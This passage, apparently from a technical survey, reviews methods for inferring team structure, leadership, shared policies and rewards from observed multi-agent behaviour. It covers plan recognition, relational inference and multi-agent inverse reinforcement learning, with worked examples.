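Planning in a game produces policies, and building some players' policies into the environment leaves a game with fewer players, so the two operations can be alternated. Suppose hunter A thinks that B and C are working together against him. An observer can model A by starting with a simple guess at his behaviour, such as heading for the nearest prey, and building it into the environment. The observer then plans jointly for B and C in the two-player game that remains. Finally, the observer returns to the original game, builds in B and C's joint plan, and finds A's best response. Changing the order or the grouping gives models of other relationships,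 such as an agent who expects a partner to betray the group.

Shum and colleagues compare this to a grammar, in which a few rules generate an unlimited number of sentences. Three agents can be divided into teams in five ways, from everyone together to everyone alone. Five agents can be divided in 52 ways, and ten in 115,975. These counts don't include differences in how the agents reason about what the others expect.

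The observer infers the structure by computing how likely each agent's moves would be under each hierarchy and applying Bayes' rule as before. Shum and colleagues tested this on a stag hunt with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for one point. At least two hunters must step on to a stag's square together to catch it, and they split 20 points. The hunt ends with the first catch. A hunter who walks past a hare gives up a guaranteed point, which makes sense if he expects help with a stag.

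Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes, each three moves long, and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. One move was often enough for both the people and the model to infer who was cooperating. Both also revised their judgments when the evidence changed, as in a scene where B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C turned aside for a hare. In another scene, people saw cooperation sooner than the model did, and giving cooperative structures a higher prior brought the model's judgments closer to theirs. In general, though, the model reached stronger conclusions faster than people did. It matched people better when it averaged over all the hierarchies than when it used only the most likely one, which suggests that people kept several explanations in mind.

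The model also predicted the hunters' next moves. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with people's, and were better than those of a model in which agents respond to one another but never plan together.

These results support the distinction between joint planning and best response, but they provide little evidence about the more elaborate alliances that the grammar allows, because the comparisons used only hierarchies one level deep. Cooperation in the scenes also meant converging on a stag, so an observer might have done fairly well just by noting which hunters were moving towards the same place. Shum and colleagues suggest harder tests, such as ones where one agent can open a door for another, and acknowledge that the computation scales poorly with group size.

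### Matching actions to a library of team plans

An older approach, multi-agent plan recognition, gives the observer a library of plans that teams are known to use. *Some Challenges in Tracking Agent Teams* (Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich, 1996) describes a simulated fighter pilot facing four enemy aircraft. The four split into two pairs, one turning left and the other right. They are carrying out a pincer, but a separate model of each aircraft can represent only a left turn or a right turn.

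Their program therefore uses the pilot's own decision-making system to model the whole enemy team. The pincer plan has two roles, a left arm and a right arm, each filled by one subteam. When the enemy split up, the current plan has too few roles for the subteams, so the program looks for a plan with two roles instead. Once it has recognised one pair as the left arm, the other must be the right. It keeps only one explanation at a time and repairs it when a prediction fails. Tambe (1996), in *Tracking Dynamic Team Activity*, treats parts of this problem as constraint satisfaction, since each role that the program fills limits the choices for the rest.

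With four opponents, tracking took 18% of the pilot's time with the team model and 71% with separate models. With separate models, the pilot ran out of time before it could detect the pincer, and it wasted effort readjusting its own manoeuvres. Much of the time saved comes from assuming that the team stays coordinated. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) inferred a team's state from its members' routine messages. They proved that if the team is coherent, the number of hypotheses grows only in proportion to the size of the plan library. Without that assumption, 10 members who could each be following any of 50 plans would produce about 10¹⁷ combinations. But if coherence is assumed, no hypothesis is correct when Alice and Rob are pursuing different plans, which is the situation that Seo and Unhelkar wanted to detect.

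Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich assumed that the observer knows who belongs to each team, or can easily tell from who is near whom. *Simultaneous Team Assignment and Behavior Recognition from Spatio-temporal Agent Traces* (Sukthankar and Sycara, 2006) dropped this assumption. A team's manoeuvre is visible only in its members' combined movement, so finding the team and recognising its behaviour depend on each other. The method samples small groups of positions at random, checks which known formations they fit, and finds the sequence of teams that best explains the whole recording. On simulated military manoeuvres, it identified both teams and behaviours more accurately than a method that grouped agents by location.

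Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, defined the general problem precisely. The recording is a grid with one row for each time step and one column for each agent, and each cell contains an action. A team plan is a smaller grid. It occurs in the recording if its columns match the actions of some set of agents, taken in any order, over consecutive time steps. The observer has to find the set of occurrences that covers every cell exactly once and has the highest total score, where each plan is scored on how good an explanation it is.

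In one example, four agents act for four steps, which gives 16 cells, one for each agent at each step. Agents 1 and 2 work together on the first step. Agent 4 works alone on that step and then joins them in a three-step plan, while agent 3 carries out the same two-step plan twice on its own. These plans cover 2, 1, 9 and 4 cells, which accounts for all 16 without overlap.

With one agent, this is manageable because each plan occupies a stretch of time, and an efficient algorithm can find the best way to divide the recording into stretches. Earlier work had found single-agent recognition hard because it used compact libraries, in which one entry can stand for a huge number of action sequences. Banerjee and colleagues wrote out every sequence, so the number of sequences was already counted in the size of their library.

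Recognizing the plans of several agents is hard even when every possible plan is written out. Banerjee and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. They started from exact cover, a problem known to be hard, in which some groups must be chosen from a collection so that every person is in exactly one chosen group. They gave each person a distinctive sequence of actions and turned each group into a team plan made up of its members' sequences. Any full explanation of the recording is then a solution to the grouping problem. Recognition is NP-complete even if every plan is for a team of three.

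This is a worst-case result, and many real recordings are easier. Banerjee and colleagues' algorithm abandons a partial explanation as soon as it cannot beat the best one found so far. Banerjee and Kraemer (2011), in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, generated possible occurrences as needed during the search instead of listing them all at the start. Sukthankar and Sycara (2008) used the order of events within plans to discard most of the library before searching it.

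*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* uses a planner to generate the plans that candidate teams would follow, instead of relying on a library of finished plans. This brings plan recognition close to inverse planning.

### What the observer has to know already

All these methods need little data about the particular team because they start with a great deal of other information.

| Method | Given in advance | Inferred from behaviour |
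|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | The recipe, its subtasks, the cost of each action, β | Who is doing which subtask |
| Composable Team Hierarchies | Everyone's rewards, the possible alliances, β | Who is cooperating with whom |
| Team tracking by Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich | Team plans, their roles, usually team membership | The current plan and who fills each role |
| Plan recognition by Banerjee and colleagues | Every possible team plan and its value | The teams and what each one did |

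An observer needs only two bits of information to choose among four equally likely allocations. By contrast, Seo and Unhelkar's learner had to fill its very large tables of rules from recordings. A few moments of teamwork are enough if the observer starts with the right short list of explanations, but they may not show that the list is wrong.

Suppose Alice is fetching a plate from a shelf beyond the tomato, but the observer has considered only the tomato and the lettuce as possible goals. After three steps, the observer is 96% sure she is going for the tomato. If the plate had been a candidate with the same prior as the others, the tomato and the plate would each have had a probability of 49%. The 96% means only that the tomato explains her steps better than the lettuce. Further steps in the same direction make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, until Alice walks past the tomato.

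An observer can sometimes detect that none of the explanations it is considering is right. If Alice heads north towards a window, her first step has a probability of about 4% under both explanations at β = 1.3, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the observer's beliefs unchanged. An observer who also checks how probable her actions were under the best explanation will notice that neither fits.

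An observer can also go wrong by underestimating how clumsy a cook is. A cook with β = 0.5 steps directly away from her goal about 13% of the time. If the observer assumes β = 1.3, one such step makes the wrong goal seem 95% likely, when it should seem 75% likely. Further steps will usually correct this, but an agent that acts on its best guess at every step may already have moved to the wrong side of the kitchen. Recording errors can cause more trouble for methods that match actions against a plan library. If 5% of recorded actions are wrong, a three-step plan for three members, which has nine actions, matches exactly only 63% of the time. Sukthankar and Sycara therefore advise against discarding plans when the data are noisy, and rank them instead.

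A partner may also be unable to do something. A person who leaves a heavy box for the robot may be dividing the work sensibly, or she may be unable to lift it. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tried to infer such limits from a few shared tasks. Their method samples possible lists of a partner's abilities, plans the task for each list, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, it made almost no errors after five tasks. The simulated partners planned sensibly within their limits, as the method assumed.

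People did not follow the plans so closely. When 15 volunteers played a cooking game under imposed restrictions, the method typically kept fewer than ten of the 500 lists it sampled for each task, and sometimes none. Tisnikar and colleagues then compared each run with a varied set of up to 50 plans per list, which reduced the error from 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 for the three kinds of partner to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27. The improvement is large, but the original errors were high. If the error is the share of the ten abilities that the method got wrong, as the values suggest, assuming that everyone could do everything would have given an error of 0.30 for the first and third kinds, each of which lacked three abilities.

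Even a correct list of a partner's abilities may not predict what the partner will do. In the same game with simulated partners, the method learned to give them fewer impossible jobs, but with two of the three kinds of partner, its plans conflicted with theirs about as often as before. Several plans were equally good, and a partner's abilities did not determine which one it would choose.

The group may not even be a team. Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich recall an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain, and dancers make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. If the observer's library contains the ballet, it will match both groups perfectly. To distinguish them, the observer needs to see a moment when the two groups would behave differently. If one runner fell, for example, the dancers might change their steps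 to keep the ballet together, while the people escaping the rain could keep running.

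## Do the members share a policy, and who responds to whom?

Sharing a policy and responding to one another are separate properties of a group, although either can make its members move alike. People running from the rain could all be following the same policy, such as heading for the nearest roof, while paying no attention to one another. Dancers may have different parts and watch each other closely.

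### When "the same policy" means something

Anyone can rewrite a set of different policies as a single policy by adding the member's identity to the inputs:

π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o),

where o is what the member observes and i is the member's name. If Alice always lifts the front of a box and Rob always lifts the back, they both follow the rule "if you are Alice, lift the front, and if you are Rob, lift the back". In this sense every team shares a policy. The claim says something only if it also restricts the inputs, usually by leaving identity out.

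Two members with the same deterministic policy and the same observations must take the same action. If they act differently, the difference has to come from somewhere else:

- Position: Alice is nearer the front of the box, so what she observes is different.
- History: they see the same thing now, but Rob has just dropped a box and his policy takes the past into account.
- Identity: the policy treats Alice and Rob differently by name.
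- Chance: the policy is random, and the two draws came out differently.

Chance alone cannot produce a reliable division of work, for the same reason that the coin-tossing copies kept jamming the sofa.

This suggests testing recordings by fitting a policy on some members and using it to predict the others. Suppose Alice, from the middle of the room, goes up 80% of the time and Rob goes up 20% of the time. If loss is the average −log₂ of the probability predicted for each choice, a policy fitted on Alice's runs has a loss of 1.92 bits on Rob's choices, while one fitted on his own earlier runs has a loss of 0.72 bits. The gap of 1.2 bits is evidence that they do not share a policy that takes these inputs. If Rob chose as Alice does, both policies would have a loss of 0.72 bits.

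The test is informative only about situations that both members meet. If Alice always works at the top of the room and Rob at the bottom, the recording doesn't show what either would do in the other's place. An input missing from the model can also look like a difference in policy, for example if only Rob wears a headset and someone is giving him instructions. A model that ignores most of what affects the members' actions will predict everyone equally badly, which is not evidence that they share a policy.

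### What sharing buys

If the members share a policy, the imitator can learn about all of them from each member's data. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016) built a method on this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. In their model, swarm members are interchangeable, with the same reward and policy, and each observes only its neighbourhood.

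If swapping members does not change the probabilities of the starting states, every member provably expects the same future reward from the same local observation. The imitator then needs to find only one reward function, and can use existing single-agent algorithms to find it. These algorithms guess a reward, find a good policy for it, compare that policy's behaviour with the recording, and revise the guess.

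One test used 200 simulated particles, each of which kept turning towards its neighbours' average heading, with some random error. The learner observed only the angle between a particle's heading and that average. It inferred a reward that was highest when the particle's heading matched the average (other rewards could explain the same behaviour), and particles trained on this reward lined up much as the originals had. They lined up considerably better when the learner used data from the whole swarm rather than from one particle. A second test, on a grid of 10,000 simulated atoms that copied the majority of their neighbours, gave the same pattern. Pooling the members' data was bound to be valid here because the simulations made them all identical. Šošić and colleagues had also chosen an observation that contained exactly what the particles were reacting to.

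Data from 200 members contain less information than 200 independent recordings, because the members influence one another. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, an average over all 200 would be about as precise as an average over ten independent members. Šošić and colleagues found that the dependence between two particles fell with the number of neighbours separating them, so a large swarm should lose less precision than this. *Show me what you want* (2023), a later work on robot swarms, also used inverse reinforcement learning, to design a swarm's behaviour from demonstrations.

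Motorway drivers are a harder case, because they obviously differ. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, nevertheless gave every simulated vehicle the same policy. They assumed that all drivers have the same kinds of observations and actions and the same reward function, and that a driver's reward does not depend on what the others do at that moment. They call these assumptions idealisations. Some cars accelerate faster than others, a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so, and some people care more about a smooth ride. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), argues that the assumptions often hold approximately.

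The method is a special case of the one by Song and colleagues, with a single policy and a single discriminator for all vehicles. Training started with few controlled vehicles, added ten more every 200 rounds, and finished with 100. The data came from 45 minutes of traffic on each of two American highways. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained a policy in one vehicle at a time while the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. The policy trained in many vehicles at once stayed closer to the human drivers' paths over 20 seconds, and it caused fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. Its error also grew much more slowly as the number of controlled vehicles rose.

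This is good evidence for training the copies together, but it does not show that drivers share a policy, because both methods in the main test used one policy for all 100 vehicles. The shared policy could also drive different vehicles differently. Its inputs included the vehicle's length and width, so it could drive a lorry differently from a car, and its network had a memory, so it could take account of how a vehicle had been moving. The review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) describes a later variant that captures individual driving styles. Methods of this kind typically give the shared policy a hidden "style" input and train it so that the style can be inferred from the driving.

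### Several types of member

Between one policy for everyone and one for each member, there is the option of sorting members into types. Le and colleagues' policies for football roles are an example, since everyone who fills a role shares its policy. Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Multi-type Mean Field Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, used types mainly to simplify what each member has to respond to. Members of a type have the same possible actions and the same reward function, but each still has its own policy parameters. Instead of tracking every other member's action, a member responds to

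ã = Σₘ αₘ āₘ,

where āₘ is the average action of type m and αₘ is a learned weight. With 60 members of 15 types, this replaces 59 separate actions with 15 averages.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Berlin road network with 50 or 60 agents, each representing 100 vehicles, and 5 to 15 types of agent with different homes and workplaces. The method learned faster than three rival methods, and its lead grew with the number of agents and types. Some of this lead came from training several discriminators for each agent rather than from the weighted types, since that change alone made learning faster in a separate test.

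The designers specified the types in the Berlin experiment, so it does not show that an imitator could discover them. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) covers cases in which types must be learned from observation, but its agents learned from rewards, not demonstrations. Averaging also makes a team's behavior harder to explain. If a driver brakes because of one particular car, the average action of that car's type does not identify the car.

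### Guessing who is linked to whom

Rob responds to Alice if a change in what she does, with everything else he observes held fixed, would change the probabilities of his actions. A recording contains their movements but not this dependence. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, treat the links between members as latent variables and infer them in three steps:

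1. One network, the encoder, reads all the recorded paths and estimates how likely each type of link is for each pair.
2. A second network, the decoder, predicts how everyone will move, given a set of links drawn from those estimates.
3. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictions, so the encoder learns to propose links that help to predict the motion.

Most objects' motion stays almost the same over a single time step, so a decoder could predict well without using the links. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps ahead before it received the true positions again.

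They tested the method on simulated particles joined by invisible springs, on electric charges that attract or repel, and on oscillators that influence each other's rhythm. The table shows the percentage of links that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| | Springs | Charges | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational inference, 5 objects | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 |
| Best method based on correlation, 5 objects | 52.7 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
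| Relational inference, 10 objects | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |

The correlation methods did little better than guessing, so two objects' tendency to move together was a poor guide to whether they were linked. But springs and electric charges act on both objects at once, so success with them does not show that the method can distinguish a leader from a follower.

Good predictions did not require correct links either. With five charges, the method misclassified almost a fifth of the links. Yet after one step its prediction error was only 1% higher than that of a model given the true links, and after 20 steps it was 24% higher. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant charges hardly affect each other, so a wrong link between them barely affects the predictions. A team may also have links that rarely matter, as when a defender covers for a teammate only if that teammate falls.

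Their one experiment with a real team used four-second clips of a basketball move in which an attacker blocks a defender's path to free the player with the ball. The learned links mostly separated the ball and its handler from the other three players, which makes sense. But a model that linked everyone to everyone predicted the players' movements equally well, and there were no known true links to check the learned ones against. The method also assumes during training that links stay fixed throughout a clip, so it suits short moves better than whole matches.

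### When some members are out of sight

Relational inference needs the path of every relevant object. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIHA, a method for cases where some paths are missing. SIHA estimates the hidden agents' paths from the visible ones, applies relational inference to the completed set, and uses the inferred links to improve the estimated paths. It repeats this process five times. The table gives the percentage of correct links for five visible particles connected by springs, with different numbers of hidden particles.

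| Hidden particles | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between visible particles, ignoring hidden ones | 89.7 | 72.9 | 68.8 |
| Links between visible particles, SIHA | 99.7 | 97.2 | 93.1 |
| Links between visible and hidden particles, SIHA | 98.4 | 88.6 | 75.9 |
| Links between hidden particles, SIHA | none exist | 67.4 | 57.0 |

Leaving out the hidden particles thus made the inference less accurate even for pairs of visible particles. Guessing the hidden particles' paths recovered most of the lost accuracy. Later rounds of refinement added little, raising accuracy on visible links from 93.0% to 93.1% with five hidden particles. Links between two hidden particles were much harder to recover, and for charges and oscillators the results were close to chance.

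The improvement depends on training with complete recordings, which show the agents that are later hidden. When Gong and colleagues removed this supervision, their variants still found about 98% of the visible links with one hidden particle, but only 50% with four or five. SIHA could therefore help when a football camera sometimes loses sight of a player, but it would not help with a coach who was never filmed.

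### Groups that share the same space

Lee and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *SIGMAS*, tried to recover whole groups rather than individual links. They simulated pairs of swarms, with 12 agents each, that could fly through the same area. Members of a swarm shared the same flocking rules and settings, while the other swarm had different ones. Finding the groups therefore meant finding which agents followed the same rules, whereas in the Berlin test the designers supplied each agent's type.

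Direct links are misleading in this setting, because an agent has to watch nearby members of the other swarm to avoid hitting them. SIGMAS instead compares which others each agent attends to. It learns a table A of how much each agent's predicted movement draws on every other agent, and then computes AAᵀ, whose entry for a pair of agents is large when both attend to the same others. Suppose agent 1 divides its attention between two others as 0.9 and 0.1, agent 2 as 0.8 and 0.2, and agent 3 as 0.1 and 0.9. Agents 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while agents 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.18. A clustering algorithm then divides the agents into groups, but the analyst has to supply the number of groups.

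The adjusted Rand index, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for clustering the direct attention of an earlier model. With two groups of 12, those scores correspond to placing about 20 and 19 of the 24 agents correctly. The comparison supports the idea, but the improvement is small.

### Measuring who leads

With access to the policies themselves, an analyst can measure responses directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles. At each step they computed ∇ᵢⱼ, the gradient of agent i's action with respect to agent j's state, which measures how much a small change in j's position or velocity would alter what i does. An agent's score is its influence on the others minus their influence on it:

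Dᵢ = Σⱼ ( |∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ| ).

If the other two agents' sensitivities to agent 1 are 0.6 and 0.5, and agent 1's sensitivities to them are 0.2 and 0.1, agent 1's score is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. All the agents' scores add up to zero. Chen and colleagues call the agent with the highest score the leader.

In one run, agent 1, which started closest to the box, led for the first 12 steps as the team pushed the box upwards. Agent 2 led while they steered it between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again on the final stretch to the target. When the target was on the other side, agent 3 led the middle phase instead. Chen and colleagues repeated the training from six random starting points. In some cases the lead passed between agents as before, and in others agent 1 led throughout. An observer who knew only the task and the reward could not have predicted whether the lead would change.

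An agent with a high score may not be a leader, because agents also react to a teammate who keeps getting in the way. The gradient can also miss a response that has a threshold. If Rob stops whenever Alice comes within a metre of him, the gradient is zero while she is three metres away, because a small change in her position does not affect what he does.

Chen and colleagues' measure is the only method described here for inferring links, groups and leaders that needs the policies. The others work from recordings, although SIHA needs complete recordings for training. An analyst could compute the same gradients for a policy cloned from a human team, but those gradients would describe the clone rather than the people. Suppose Alice and Rob always arrive together and a third mover, Carol, then opens the door. Carol's clone can predict the right moment from either of them, so a strong response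 to Rob in the clone does not show that the real Carol was watching him.

### Following or reacting to the same thing

Two members may move together because one follows the other or because both react to the same thing. A shared policy makes the second explanation more likely, since members with the same policy and similar observations tend to act alike even when neither responds to the other.

Suppose a light flashes before half of the turns in a corridor, and no camera records it. Alice and Rob each turn right 90% of the time after a flash and 10% of the time without one, and neither looks at the other. Rob then turns right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time when Alice does, and 18% of the time when she does not. In a second pair, there is no light. Alice turns right at random half of the time, and Rob copies her choice 82% of the time and otherwise turns the other way. Each combination of turns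 has the same probability in both pairs, so no amount of this data can distinguish them.

An experimenter could distinguish them by telling Alice privately when to turn, on a random schedule that has nothing to do with the light.

| How often Rob turns right | Rob follows Alice | Both react to the light |
|---|---|---|
| When Alice turns right by her own choice | 82% | 82% |
| When Alice goes straight by her own choice | 18% | 18% |
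| When the experimenter makes Alice turn right | 82% | 50% |
| When the experimenter makes Alice go straight | 18% | 50% |

The instruction must not reach Rob, or it becomes another common cause. A positive result does not establish how Alice's turn affected him. He may have watched her, or he may have felt the box swing. Telling these apart requires another test, such as putting a screen between Alice and Rob.

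Recording the light would also help. On occasions with a flash, Rob in the second column turns right 90% of the time whatever Alice does, so her choice no longer improves the prediction. This check works only for causes that have been recorded.

Time lags provide weaker evidence. Kipf and colleagues mention Granger causality, an older method that tests whether one series' past improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past allows. If Rob regularly turns half a second after Alice, her past movements will improve predictions of his, but he may just be slower to react to the light. Lags are better for ruling responses out. Rob cannot be responding to a turn that Alice has not yet begun, though he may have noticed her preparing for it. He is also unlikely to be responding to one that began a twentieth of a second earlier, because people need about a fifth of a second to react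 to something they see. Football tracks with ten frames a second can barely resolve such differences.

The same uncertainty affects swarms. Šošić and colleagues assumed that members react to their neighbours, but they acknowledge that in general a central controller could be directing them all. Dependence between their particles faded with distance, as it would if members responded locally, whereas a single broadcast command would affect near and distant members alike. But local gusts of wind could also make neighbours turn together. Pushing one member off course would distinguish these explanations, because its neighbours would turn after it only if they were responding to it.

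Recorded matches sometimes contain accidents that serve the same purpose as deliberately moving a defender. If a defender slips for reasons unrelated to the play and his teammate immediately moves across to cover, a shared reaction to the ball is unlikely to explain the teammate's movement. Such moments are rare, and an analyst has to check that the slip did not also change what the attackers did, because the teammate may have been responding to them.

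## Can the team's objective and its rule for assigning work be recovered?

When a defender covers for a teammate who has slipped, he may be trying to stop the team conceding a goal, or he may only want to avoid being blamed for one. His run looks the same in a recording of the match either way. A coach planning to change how players earn their bonuses would like to know the defender's motive, because the defender would behave differently under the new scheme depending on which it was.

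Inverse reinforcement learning represents the demonstrators' motives as a reward function that would make their recorded behaviour sensible. Šošić and colleagues applied it to swarms. The inferred reward may still apply in situations where a copied policy has no data. For example, someone who knows that Alice wants boxes at the flag can predict what she will do in a room she has never entered.

### One member's reward is already ambiguous

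Suppose Alice works alone with light boxes. A reward of zero for every outcome explains any recording of her, because it makes all behaviour equally good, as Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) note in *Computational Rationalization*. An observer can rule out a zero reward by assuming, as with the cooks, that she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), because she would then act at random if her reward were zero. But the predicted behaviour stays the same if her rewards are doubled and β is halved.

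Rewards can also differ in a less obvious way. Let Φ be any function of the state, and let

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 5 in the top half of the room and 0 in the bottom half. Alice then gains five points whenever she enters the top half and loses five whenever she leaves it. These bonuses cancel on any route that starts and ends at a flag in the bottom half, so her best route stays the same. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same problem arises with teams, because such bonuses leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

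### Does Alice care about Rob's boxes?

Teams add an ambiguity of their own. In a game with a single round, let rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be member i's reward, where a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. Add any term g(a₋ᵢ) that depends only on what the others do. When the member compares two of its own actions, the term cancels:

[rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + g(a₋ᵢ)] − [rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + g(a₋ᵢ)] = rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ).

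Adding g therefore changes neither the member's best responses nor the game's equilibria. The observer cannot learn g from the member's mistakes either, because the factor exp(βg) multiplies the weight of every action and cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities.

Suppose Alice and Rob can each carry one light box or rest. The table gives four rewards that one of them might have.

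| | Boxes delivered by the pair | Alice's own boxes | Rob's own boxes | Alice's lead over Rob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Alice carries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Rob carries | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice wants the pair to deliver as much as possible, counts only her own boxes, or wants to beat Rob. In each case, carrying a box earns her exactly one more point than resting, whatever Rob does. With β = 1 she carries 73% of the time in all three cases, and the same holds for Rob. A recording of both carrying therefore fits a shared reward and two private ones equally well.

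Her possible rewards have the form "own boxes plus c times Rob's boxes", where c is 1 if she is a team player, 0 if she is indifferent to Rob, and −1 if she is his rival. Data from this game gives no information about c, however much of it is collected.

### What later rounds reveal

Over several rounds, Alice can influence what Rob does later, so the term no longer cancels. Suppose a crate blocks Rob's path. Alice can carry her own box this round, or she can clear the crate, which lets Rob deliver two boxes next round instead of none. Carrying is worth 1 to her and clearing is worth 2c, so if she plans well, she clears the crate only if c is at least one half. Seeing her clear it would therefore rule out both indifference and rivalry, unless she did it because she likes a tidy room. To check, the observer needs to see whether she also clears crates that block nobody.

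Some of the ambiguity remains however long they work. Suppose Rob carries 80% of the time in a certain situation, and Alice gets an extra point whenever he carries there but loses four whenever he rests. This adjustment to her reward averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so it gives her no reason to seek or avoid the situation. With a new partner who carries only half the time, the adjustment would average −1.5, and she might start to avoid the situation. An observer who had watched her only with Rob could not have predicted this.

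### Every reward that fits

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the set of all rewards consistent with a team's behaviour, which they call the feasible set. Their example is a two-player stag hunt in which the recording shows both hunters going for the stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, the observer learns only that neither hunter would gain by switching to the hare alone. The recording places no limit on what a hunter would earn if his partner went for the hare. With one feasible choice of values, a hunter should go for the stag whatever his partner does. With another, the game has additional equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals. Both choices fit the recording, but they differ on what a hunter should do if his partner switches to the hare.

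Freihaut and Ramponi narrow the set by assuming noisy choices, so that the frequencies of the less common actions carry information too. In their example each hunter earns 3 if both go for the stag, 1 if both go for the hare, and 0 if they differ. One hunter has β = 0.5 and goes for the stag 78% of the time. The other has β = 1 and does so 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of the stag when the partner hunts the stag, and y the advantage of the hare when the partner hunts the hare. The frequencies then give two equations:

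ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 0.5 × (0.89x − 0.11y)

ln(0.89 / 0.11) = 1 × (0.78x − 0.22y)

The solution, x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, is correct, but the observer had to know both values of β and that the hunters' payoffs were symmetric. If both hunters had the same β and went for the stag equally often, the two equations would be the same and would not determine x and y. Also, x and y are only differences between payoffs, so the recording would be the same if each hunter earned an extra 100 points whenever his partner hunted the stag.

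They also say that the noise guarantees a single equilibrium, which is true in this game only if the hunters are erratic enough. With β = 5 for both hunters, there is an equilibrium in which the hunters nearly always hunt the stag and another in which they hunt the hare more than 99% of the time.

For longer games with two players, Freihaut and Ramponi show that the usual single-agent theory can recover only an average,

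R̃(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b),

where ν(b | s) is how often the other player chooses action b in state s. This is why the bonus for Rob's carrying was invisible as long as it averaged zero. They can recover more if the reward is separable, meaning that it is a sum of one part for each player's action, and if the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. The reward is then unique up to a constant.

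Knowing that the members of a cooperative team share one separable reward would help an observer in a similar way to knowing that a game is zero-sum. In the single-round box game, Alice's choices would show what her box is worth to the pair, and Rob's would show the same for his. But the observer would already have to know that they share a reward, which is often what the observer is trying to find out.

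Even the feasible set can take many samples to estimate. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 in each state for ten members with two actions each. It also grows as the inverse fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. The bound assumes that the learner can try any joint action in any state, which is impossible with footage of a real team.

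Recent theory relaxes some of these assumptions, mostly for competitive games. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives conditions for recovering both the reward and β, after fixing the overall size of the reward so that a change in one cannot offset a change in the other. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns a set of feasible rewards when the data do not determine a single one.

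Most methods assume that the agents are playing an equilibrium. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) recommends testing for coordination first. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) develops such a test and illustrates it with drones. A choice is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would have made one member better off without making another worse off. The test uses a linear program to check whether any utilities would make all the recorded choices efficient, and it constructs such utilities if they exist. Passing the test shows only that a cooperative explanation is possible.

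### Predicting without finding the true reward

Waugh and colleagues avoided choosing one reward. They assumed that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights. Their method looks for joint distributions of actions in which regret, the most a player could gain by deviating, is no higher than in the recorded behaviour, whatever the weights. Of the many distributions that meet this condition, it selects the most random.

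Waugh and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated drivers, each with four routes home, which makes 16,384 joint choices. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each joint choice occurred became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations. They then changed the game and predicted what the same drivers would do. The table shows the prediction error (lower is better). The drivers' true distribution would score about 2.7.

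| Change | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| New road | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

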